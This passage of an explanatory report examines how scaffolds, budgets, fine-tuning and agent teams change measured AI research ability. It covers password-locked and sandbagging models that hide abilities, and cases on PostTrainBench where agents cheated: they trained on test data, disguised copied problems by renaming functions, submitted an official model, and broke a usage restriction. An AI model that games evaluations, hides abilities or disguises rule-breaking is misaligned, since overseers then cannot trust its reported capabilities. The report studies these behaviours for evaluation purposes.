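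On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves the 28-point gap to 14. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points on the same questions. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions Opus depended on it more than any other model.

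The 28-point gap combines the effects of scaffold and tools, because ReAct had a web browser while the other two scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. Those two raised Opus's odds of success over ReAct by similar factors, about 3.3 and 3.6, so the tools could explain much of the gap. Starace also switched off the reasoning that models can do before they answer, which may have made explicit planning more useful than it normally is. The clearest effect among scaffolds with the same tools was that having to plan first hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models. It answered only 22.6% of the easier questions correctly that way, well below its score with the planner, actor and rater.

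In a February 2026 note, METR tested a common objection to its time horizons, that models would do much better in commercial scaffolds than in METR's own. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its earlier measurement in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier measurement in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions, rates them and carries out only the best. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR resampled the results many times and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second favoured METR's own scaffold.

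METR also checked whether it had treated the commercial scaffolds unfairly. It rescored some correct answers that its scoring code had rejected over spaces or line breaks. Opus had a budget of 8 million tokens, and its score in Claude Code still seemed to be rising at the end of that budget, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

Some doubts remain because Claude Code and Codex normally have a person checking in, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help when there was no user. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could bring moderate gains. It also thinks a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do better there, but probably wouldn't more than double the time horizon. If a model's measured horizon were just below a milestone, a gain much smaller than doubling would be enough to cross it.

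### Why the studies disagree

Later studies have found both large and small effects. Some of the largest come from Li, Zhou and colleagues, who report these success rates on the 63 command-line tasks:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Company's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |

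Claude solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in PI. Each task counted only once, but the drop is about three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. Claude's lead over GPT in OpenHands, 36 tasks to 31, could easily be due to chance.

Other studies found much smaller differences. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points, though tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. On AI research tasks, Li, Yang and colleagues ran two models in three scaffolds each and a third model, Claude Opus 4.7, in two. A model's best score out of three runs differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds, and its average differed by up to 0.055.

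*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that on 642 software tasks the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The 0.3% makes the scaffold's effect look smaller than it is, because outcomes on single tasks vary so much. If about half of the attempts succeed, these shares correspond to standard deviations of about 2.7 percentage points between scaffolds and about 8 points between models. One of the three models scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

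Much of the disagreement between studies comes from which scaffolds they compared. Scores tend to be close when every scaffold has the basic parts working, and far apart when one lacks something the model needs. The PI scaffold, for example, has no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs in it hung on a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, which may help explain why it did so well there.

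Training models to act as agents can give them such habits and so make the scaffold matter less. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives scores for different scaffolds on one set of software tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Scores near the top have less room to vary, but the ratio between the highest and lowest odds of success also fell, from 2.3 to 1.3. Starace's results for Opus 4.7 are a reason not to assume that this trend holds everywhere.

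The studies also measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for price, so a model that scores higher at greater expense gets less credit in their analysis. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of five models and five agent designs on six benchmarks in which the model mattered more than the design. A scaffold that mainly saves tokens will also look unimportant when the budget is large and essential when it is small.

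On tasks lasting hours, a bad scaffold can cut a score by tens of points, while choosing between good general-purpose scaffolds usually changes it by only a few. Evaluators can avoid most of the error from a bad scaffold by running two or three well-tested scaffolds and taking the best result, as Gundlach and colleagues recommend for measuring a system's maximum ability.

Tailored scaffolds could raise scores further. Li, Yang and colleagues ran only four rounds of automatic improvement, which raised average scores by 0.12 on the three tasks used for tuning and by 0.06 on similar tasks, with no clear gain on other kinds of task. A company could run many more rounds on its own research. A decisive comparison would use research projects lasting days, give every scaffold the same tools and ample tokens, and include models trained inside the scaffolds being tested.

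### Teams of agents

Anthropic reported in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September, after 11 days of largely autonomous work. According to Martin and colleagues, early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that tracks how the statements depend on each other and which ones are ready to prove. Evaluators who tested Claude before that move would have recorded a failure that better software could fix.

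In November, Martin and colleagues reported that 1,000 agents running a newer model had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and all of them shared a code repository and a database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. The agents used a third as many output tokens as the first team. The two projects are not directly comparable, because the second team started with a list of intermediate statements and 47 results already proved in the first project.

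A single agent would need more than three years to work as many hours as the team. It might avoid some duplicated work, but a test lasting a few days couldn't show whether it would finish. Yet the team's agents averaged only about 2 million output tokens each. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a smaller project, in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler. It took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

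Teams can also search differently from separate agents. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* by 冷眸 (2026), a Chinese-language digest of Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), reports the results of a search for security flaws in 15 software projects. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million. The team had searched more of the code, and within the same core directories both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. But only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so each found some that the other missed.

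A team of agents may add nothing on work that is hard to divide. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no significant advantage for a team on simulated household tasks. Even with two to three times the computing budget, the team only tied with the single agent, at 73.9%. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), agents tried to improve a script that trains a language model. The single agent improved early but soon levelled off, while the team of specialists started more slowly, so a short test would favour the single agent.

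A single-agent test is therefore a reasonable substitute for testing a team when each step depends on the one before, but a poor one when the work splits into many pieces that a program can check. AI research includes both kinds of work. On the arithmetic question, a team could train models on twenty versions of the data at once, but somebody would still have to decide what the results mean. Anthropic found that agents cooperate well when they treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle to work together as long-lived peers. The Fermat result may therefore overstate what a team could do on a research project with no automatic checker. Still, if a company uses teams of agents for its own research, evaluators need to test a team as well, because a negative finding from a single agent doesn't show that a team would also fail.

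## How fine-tuning changes the score

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, unlike a larger budget or a better scaffold. For research tasks, it usually has two stages. Developers first train the model to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then have it attempt tasks and reinforce the attempts that score well (reinforcement learning, or RL).

### Training on worked examples

A worked example of research is a full record of an agent doing a task, including the commands it ran, the errors it hit and how it got past them. Published papers and code leave most of this out. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, therefore generated the records automatically, in five steps:

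1. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 machine-learning topics, found a public dataset for most of them, and wrote starter code and a scoring program for each.
2. GPT-5 ran each task as a trial and repaired or rewrote the faulty ones, which left 555 working tasks.
3. GPT-5 attempted each task up to 256 times, producing about 34,000 records.
4. The researchers kept the 17,000 best records that were short enough to train on whole.
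5. They trained smaller Qwen models to reproduce each step in those records.

On MLGym, a set of AI research tasks, the average score rose by between 5.7% and 9.1%, depending on model size. On MLAgentBench, which uses different code and scoring, the largest model rose from 0.13 to 0.42 on a normalised scale, though scores varied widely between runs. The original models mostly failed by making the same useless edits until they ran out of steps. The trained models got out of these loops and tried something else, and their most common failure became submitting work in the wrong format. A prompt can include an instruction not to repeat the same edits, but it has room for only a few long examples of what to do instead.

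### Reinforcement learning

In RL, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and a program runs and scores each one. A common method compares each score rᵢ with the group's average:

advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − average of r

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four attempts score 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.3, so only the third attempt becomes more likely. If all four score zero, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

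RL can find strategies that nobody demonstrated. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives an example from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to imitate the humans might run the program less often, even though running it frequently suits the model.

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) trained two small models with RL on machine-learning competitions, then tested them on competitions left out of the training, including some from a separate benchmark, DSBench. The scores are average percentiles on the real competitions' leaderboards.

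| Model | MLE-Dojo | DSBench | Training (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before RL | 7.3 | 17.1 | – |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after standard RL | 15.2 | 25.7 | 883 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before RL | 9.6 | 23.9 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after standard RL | 18.8 | 31.2 | 1,174 |
| Nemotron-120B, no added training | 20.5 | 31.7 | – |

Reinforcement learning roughly doubled both models' scores on MLE-Dojo and brought the 9-billion-parameter model close to the score of one with 120 billion. An evaluator who tested only the original 9B model would have measured about half the score it could reach after a few weeks of training on a handful of chips.

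A single RL run also doesn't show how much training can raise the score. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), a 4B model whose reward accounted for running time as well as score did 19.2% better on average than the same model rewarded for score alone. That average covers 22 machine-learning tasks and leaves out the largest and smallest improvements.

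### Does RL add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or helps it use the ones it has. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 RL-trained models with the models they started from on physics and mathematics problems. It divides the change in score into finishing (answering before the tokens run out), reliability (being right more often when the model finishes) and reach (solving problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time).

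With budgets of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change, and the original models closed most of that gap when given more tokens. With ample tokens, most of the gain was in reliability, and reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved, and 3.5% of those differences held up. But other researchers have reported that longer RL training expands the set of problems a model can solve.

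If these results carry over to research, evaluators without access to fine-tuning could make up part of the difference with a larger budget or, if someone can identify the right answer, with repeated attempts. But a gain in reliability can matter more in a long project than in a single problem. If a project has ten steps, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time finishes without an error 35% of the time, while one that gets each right 97% of the time does so 74% of the time. Greater reliability could therefore let a model cross a milestone it used to miss, even if it has learned nothing new about any single step.

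### METR's 2024 experiment

In March 2024, METR published an early attempt to measure how much a company's further training adds compared with an outsider's work on prompts and tools. It compared three versions of GPT-4: the model before any further training, the first public release, and the June 2023 update. It also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agents attempted 195 tasks, with 500,000 tokens for each.

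In the same simple scaffold, raw GPT-4 succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and the June update on about 30%. METR estimated that OpenAI's training added 26 percentage points, about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR then revised the prompts, added tools, and fine-tuned a second copy of the model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score by another 8 points, to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

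METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent, although METR still expected substantial room for improvement. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 26-point gain may be too high. The 8-point gain may be too low, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service allowed only supervised training. Only one of the 195 tasks was an AI research task.

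Later results suggest that the conclusion does not hold for small models on research tasks. Cai and colleagues started with models that could already follow instructions and still got large gains on MLAgentBench. But these models had low initial scores, so they had more room to improve than a leading model would. A similar public test on a leading model, with full access to its weights, would be more informative.

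### Recovering a known hidden ability

Evaluators normally can't tell how much of a model's ability fine-tuning has missed. To make this measurable, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, using the score with the password as the target.

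A few good demonstrations, and sometimes just one, recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, probably because each answer contains so little information. Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the scores above Llama's own but often left them far below the target, regardless of the number of demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no demonstrations if a program can recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors in code, provided the locked model already gave some good answers. In mathematics, RL did much worse because the locked model was almost never right, which left little success to reinforce. An evaluator could face the same problem on a frontier research task.

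Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder version in which one team hid models' abilities and another looked for them. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden abilities, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task recovered them in every model that had them. Taylor and colleagues describe this result as consistent with earlier work, including Hofstätter and colleagues' *The Elicitation Game* (2025). *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) still calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach and a strong one.

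Training on a different task was less dependable. It worked well on a model that hid its ability across many tasks, but had almost no effect on one that hid it only on hacking tasks. An evaluator who trains a model on coding problems therefore can't assume that this will also reveal its research ability.

These recovery rates are probably higher than fine-tuning would achieve on research tasks. The tasks tested had clear answers, and an ability that researchers planted may be easier to bring out than one that training never made prominent. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. A model that underperforms on purpose might also resist training in ways that the tested models did not.

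### Where elicitation ends and teaching begins

If fine-tuning raises a score, the model may have had the ability already or may have learned it from the fine-tuning data. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some prompt can bring it out without supplying it. For example, the prompt may ask the model to translate French as a professional would, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Fine-tuning data can likewise bring out an ability or supply it, and researchers have proposed several ways to tell which has happened.

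**The amount of data.** An ability that appears after one demonstration was probably there before. But a count of examples is a crude measure, because one record of a research project contains far more information than one multiple-choice answer. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information in bits instead:

excess description length = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

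Here ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on training example i the first time it processes that example, and L is the trained model's average error on new examples. Suppose the error falls from 3 bits to 0.5 over 100 examples. The model has absorbed 2 × 2.5 = 5 bits if the error drops to 0.5 after the first two examples, but about 125 bits if it falls steadily over all 100. Both cases could have the same accuracy before training and the same accuracy after it.

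*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. That makes the measure promising, but it would be hard to apply to research write-ups because learning the demonstrator's style also lowers the prediction error and so adds to the information counted.

The gain from fine-tuning depends partly on how many weights are trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and that training a few thousand to tens of thousands recovered 95%. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar restriction to separate existing behaviours from new ones. Before this training, one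 Qwen model sometimes falsely claimed to have run code. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters on examples of this brought the behaviour to 64% of the level reached by training all of them. For two behaviours the model had never shown, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. Training all the parameters removed the difference between existing and new behaviours. Any of the models could produce these behaviours, so the method may not work as well for a difficult skill.

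The share of compute used in fine-tuning works better as a measure of how easily somebody could repeat the result than as a test of whether the training was elicitation. Training that uses a tiny fraction of the original compute seems unlikely to teach much, but by that criterion nearly all fine-tuning would count as elicitation, including training that supplies the answers. The 4B model that Yang, Sarwar and colleagues trained shows roughly how small the fraction can be. If its original training covered 20 trillion tokens, it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, at the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The 883 GPU-hours of RL, on A100 chips running at their full rated speed, come to at most 10²¹ operations, or about 0.2% of the original, yet the model's score on MLE-Dojo doubled.

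**Transfer to unseen tasks.** Improvement on tasks unlike the training examples rules out simple memorisation. Taylor and colleagues trained models on one winning game of tic-tac-toe, and most then won nearly every game. But the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves. Training on this game also did little for performance on other tasks, even in the model that improved broadly when trained on different ones. By contrast, METR reported in April 2026 that a little fine-tuning raised four models' ability to follow instructions about how they reason from 2.9% to 8.8%, on tasks unlike those in the training set. Transfer still doesn't show whether training elicited a skill or taught it, because a well-taught skill also transfers, and the hidden hacking ability did not emerge after training on other tasks.

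None of these tests gives a sharp boundary between eliciting an ability and teaching it. The distinction matters less for a research automation milestone, though, because the company can use the ability either way. Fine-tuning still needs some limit, since unlimited training could turn almost any model into a different and better one. A workable rule would count any fine-tuning the company could plausibly do before the next test. Evaluators would test the fine-tuned model on unseen tasks and report how much data and compute the training took.

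### Why evaluators often cannot do it

Outside evaluators often can't fine-tune a closed model, or can use only the kind of training its developer sells, as METR did in 2024. Kane and colleagues point out that fine-tuning services could let outsiders run fine-tuning tests without seeing the weights, but this depends on the terms of access.

Even a company with full access needs good training data. Cai and colleagues could use GPT-5 as a teacher because their own models were much weaker. A company testing its best model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, and human experts are slow and may work in ways that don't suit the model. Taylor and colleagues warn that ideal demonstrations may be impossible to produce for open-ended work such as research, and that examples from another model could disrupt how a reasoning model thinks.

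RL doesn't need demonstrations, but it has to run and score every attempt. On the arithmetic question, each attempt involves training several small language models. If that takes ten GPU-hours, eight attempts at each of 1,000 such questions take 80,000 GPU-hours, about 90 times what the 4B model's training used. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues cut their costs to about a third by running only around 10% of the groups of attempts and having a copy of the model predict the scores of the rest. This works when the model can predict the outcome from the code, which is least likely for an experiment worth doing. A program would also have to score the write-ups, and a weak scoring rule would reward those that merely look convincing.

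Once a model's weights are published, outside evaluators can fine-tune it as they like, but so can anyone else, for as long as copies exist. Redwood Research argues that a developer probably can't assemble a test team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. A developer that keeps its weights secure can retest the model when training methods improve and restrict its use if the result is worrying. After publication, the developer can still retest the model but can't take the weights back, so a finding before release that the milestone is uncrossed has to allow for fine-tuning that nobody has yet tried.

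## What more time and compute did on AI research tasks

Most of the evidence on time and compute budgets comes from hacking, software and mathematics, where an agent soon learns whether it has succeeded. AI research has been measured less, partly because each attempt uses accelerators as well as tokens. RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, is an early and careful comparison of agents with humans on AI research tasks.

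### RE-Bench: the winner depended on the time limit

RE-Bench consists of seven small research engineering problems. In two, the agent speeds up existing code. In the other five, it repairs a damaged language model, predicts the best settings for a large training run from small experiments, builds a language model without some of the usual mathematical operations, trains GPT-2 to answer questions, or writes a scaffold that helps another model solve programming problems. On each problem, the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1.

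Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. The agents used models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Humans and agents could both divide their total time among several attempts and keep the best result.

With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the humans. With eight hours, the humans were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the humans, which helped most when time was short, but the humans gained more from each additional hour. A government that saw only the two-hour result might have concluded that AI had overtaken human researchers, but the 32-hour result alone would have reassured it.

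Comparing humans and agents over equal hours also hides a large difference in cost. An eight-hour agent run cost about $123 in tokens, while an expert received about $1,855 on average, enough to pay for about 15 agent runs.

Wijk and colleagues cautioned that a good score on RE-Bench may overstate an agent's research ability, because real research projects last months, involve large codebases and often give slow or unclear feedback. They also noted that the scores may understate what the models could do, because the team put limited effort into elicitation and spent little on each run.

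In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker (2026) recalls that the best score kept rising with the number of attempts as METR collected more data, although its staff had expected the curve to flatten because the models of the time seemed so clumsy. A single long attempt typically leveled off, but a simple scaffold could get around this by running many short attempts and keeping the best. This works on RE-Bench because the agent can usually see its score as it goes.

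RE-Bench now matters mostly as part of a larger test, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which combines its problems with other software, machine-learning and security tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that this suite was unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours, so RE-Bench's eight-hour problems are too short to find the limit of the best current models.

### PostTrainBench: ten hours to train a small model

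*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the arithmetic question used as an example throughout, because the agent has to train a language model. Each agent received a small base model (one not trained to follow instructions), a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 accelerator. It had to find its own data and write its own training code. The full test pairs four base models, of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, with seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), creative writing and health advice.

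The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, produced models that scored 23.2% on average. The untrained base models scored 7.5%, and the versions that their developers had officially trained scored 51.1%. These are weighted averages, in which benchmark i has the weight

wᵢ ∝ 1 / (official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ)

With these weights, the overall score can be converted into the average share of the official gain that the agent recovered:

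(23.2 − 7.5) / (51.1 − 7.5) ≈ 36%

That share varies across the benchmarks. On function calling, the average score of Opus's models rose from 1.5% to 75.9%, which is 89% of the official gain. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, it rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, which is 61% of the official gain but about what random guessing would score (25%). The base models had scored below chance because they often failed to answer in the required format. These two benchmarks account for 60% of Opus's overall gain.

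The 7.5% baseline was itself weakly elicited. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt and dropped the chat format, the same base models scored 18.1% with no training. Compared with that score, ten hours of work by the best agent added only about five points. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach around 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but they think getting close to 50% will probably take harder methods such as reinforcement learning.

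Agents did beat the official models in a few narrow cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. But Google had trained its model for general use, and the agent had only one benchmark to improve.

### What changed when Rank and colleagues reran the agents

Rank and colleagues also varied the time limit. With a one-hour limit, agents reached about 10% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours.

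One example run shows how the time limit can affect the work. Opus 4.5 started training Gemma-3-4B on about 203,000 coding examples. The command timed out after nearly six hours, with 38% of the training done and an estimated nine hours to go. Opus then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and raised the model's score on a coding test from zero to 37.3% before time ran out. The first attempt had used more than half of the available time and could not have finished within the limit. A longer limit would have let it finish, but a better researcher would have estimated the training time before starting.

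Rank and colleagues also tried 20-hour runs but abandoned them because agents often stopped before ten hours had passed, so the longer limit made no difference in those cases.

Raising the reasoning effort had mixed effects. Switching GPT-5.3 Codex from medium to high effort raised its score from 13.8% to 17.8% and multiplied its token use by 2.8. The same change lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score from 19.7% to 17.2% and nearly doubled its token use. Rank and colleagues suspect that the longer runs forced the scaffold to summarise earlier work more often, and that the agent lost useful information each time. Each setting had only a few runs, so part of either difference could be due to chance.

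The scaffold could matter more than the time limit:

| Model | Company's own scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% | 17.3% |

OpenCode is an open-source scaffold that works with models from many companies. An outside evaluator who used only OpenCode would have found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 7.7%, barely above the 7.5% for doing no training. In OpenAI's scaffold, the same model was among the better agents. Each OpenCode score comes from a single pass over the tasks, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain, but the 12-point gap between the model's scores in the two scaffolds is hard to explain by chance.

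### Cheating can push the score either way

The rules forbade training on the test data or submitting a different model. Rank and colleagues had a language model check each run for violations, and flagged runs received the base model's score. Among the agents added in a later round of testing, they found 23 cases of contamination, where test questions or close copies had got into the training data.

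Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, was also flagged most often, 12 times across 84 runs. In one run it copied coding problems from the test and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 gave up on training a model itself and submitted the officially trained one. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one run that it must not use OpenAI's service to generate training data, but used it for that hours later, probably because the restriction was no longer in the text it could read. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations.

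Undetected cheating would inflate an agent's score, but detected cheating lowers it, because the agent gets no credit for the honest result it might have achieved. Eight of Opus's 12 flags were on HumanEval, a coding test where it had only 12 runs. If each flag belonged to a different run, two-thirds of those runs were scored as if no training had happened. Opus's 24.7% on HumanEval is therefore a poor measure of how well it can train a model to write code. To judge whether it can, evaluators would need to repeat the runs without giving the agent access to the test data.

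### Later PostTrainBench scores

The version of *PostTrainBench* on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the best agent at 27.9% and the official models still at 51.1%. Wizwand's *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench* lists higher scores from May 2026. The ANDES method reached 31.9% with the model GLM-4.7, which scored about 20% with the scaffold alone. Rank and colleagues had found that GLM-4.7 did no better in OpenCode than the untrained base models.

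Wizwand's figures can't be compared directly with the paper's because they use a different average, in which the official models score 44.8%. They still suggest that better elicitation can greatly improve the results of a model that first looked incapable of the task. None of these scores covers models released in the second half of 2026, so they don't show how close today's best agents are to the official results.

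Epoch AI, a research group that republishes results from the public leaderboard, shows the scaffold used for each score, so readers can watch for differences like the 12-point gap for GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

### Becker's case for more labour

Becker argues that many benchmarks understate what models can do because evaluators don't let them do enough work. He calls labour "adequate" when a model can spend tokens until its score stops rising or, if cost matters, until it has cost more than a human would on the same task.

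He uses RE-Bench as his measured example. On PostTrainBench, he notes that several agents stopped after two to four hours and that longer runs tended to have higher scores. He adds that the agents spent orders of magnitude less on tokens than was spent on the official training they were compared with.

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Becker says that human researchers with PhDs, taking the best of three attempts, scored around twice as high as the best agent but had four times as long. Giving the agents less time was reasonable in April 2025, he says, because the best models at that time stopped improving after a few hours. He expects the models of April 2026 to make much better use of a larger budget.

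Becker makes a similar case about WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The benchmark's creator thinks each would take a human a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, whereas agents spend at most a few dollars per run. Becker thinks recent models might saturate the test if they could spend as much as a human would cost.

Only part of this comes from running the same agents again with more time or more attempts:

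| Benchmark | What reruns found | What remains a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | The best score kept rising with more attempts | Similar gains when the agent can't see its score |
| PostTrainBench | Between one and ten hours, scores rose, but one agent levelled off at five | Agents that stop early would gain by continuing |
| PaperBench | Tripling the time limit raised o1's score slightly | Newer models would gain much more |
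| WeirdML | Becker cites no rerun | Human-level spending would greatly raise scores |

The PaperBench rerun supports Becker's account of the older models. OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% when given 12 hours and 26.0% when given 36. PaperBench also measured humans, but on only three of the papers, where they scored 41.4% after 48 hours and o1 scored 26.6%. Extra time alone was not going to close that gap for o1. Whether it would for a 2026 model is unknown, but rerunning the test could answer that.

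The PostTrainBench correlation between run length and score is weaker evidence than it looks that more time helps. Rank and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 Max's runs ended within three hours without a usable model. These runs scored badly because something went wrong, and more time might not have fixed it. Runs that are going well may also last longer because the agent still has promising things to try. To test whether extra time itself raises scores, evaluators could take agents that stopped early, tell half of them to continue until the ten hours are up, and compare the results.

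PostTrainBench also limits the agent to ten hours on one accelerator, while official training takes thousands of GPU-hours. A company automating its own research would raise both that limit and the token budget, and none of these benchmarks measures how agents perform when both are raised.

Becker is probably right about the direction of the error, since scores rose with time or attempts in most of the reruns, but its size is much less certain. He says that METR does not yet know the limits of using more tokens, and that this approach suits some work better than other work. Large software projects that divide into parts are good candidates, as are experiments that benefit from trying many options that each take few resources.

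### METR's harder tasks and longer horizons

In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) also failed to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities when it tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged from the wider evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise.

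In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with ten business days of access. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its result is measured, whereas performance on another task, a set of conceptual arguments with human ratings, depends on judgement.

METR (2026) then found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks that a program can check, mainly because of Mythos 5.2's speedrun result. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

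In November, METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to its full title, these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the length of task frontier models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

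A doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase in a year. If the trend continued, models would go from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a 160-hour working month in a little over seven months. The trend covers tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers, so it doesn't show when AI will automate research.

The trend is also more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months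 of progress, which is a large error for a trigger set at a particular number of hours.

### Would more elicitation close the judgement gap?

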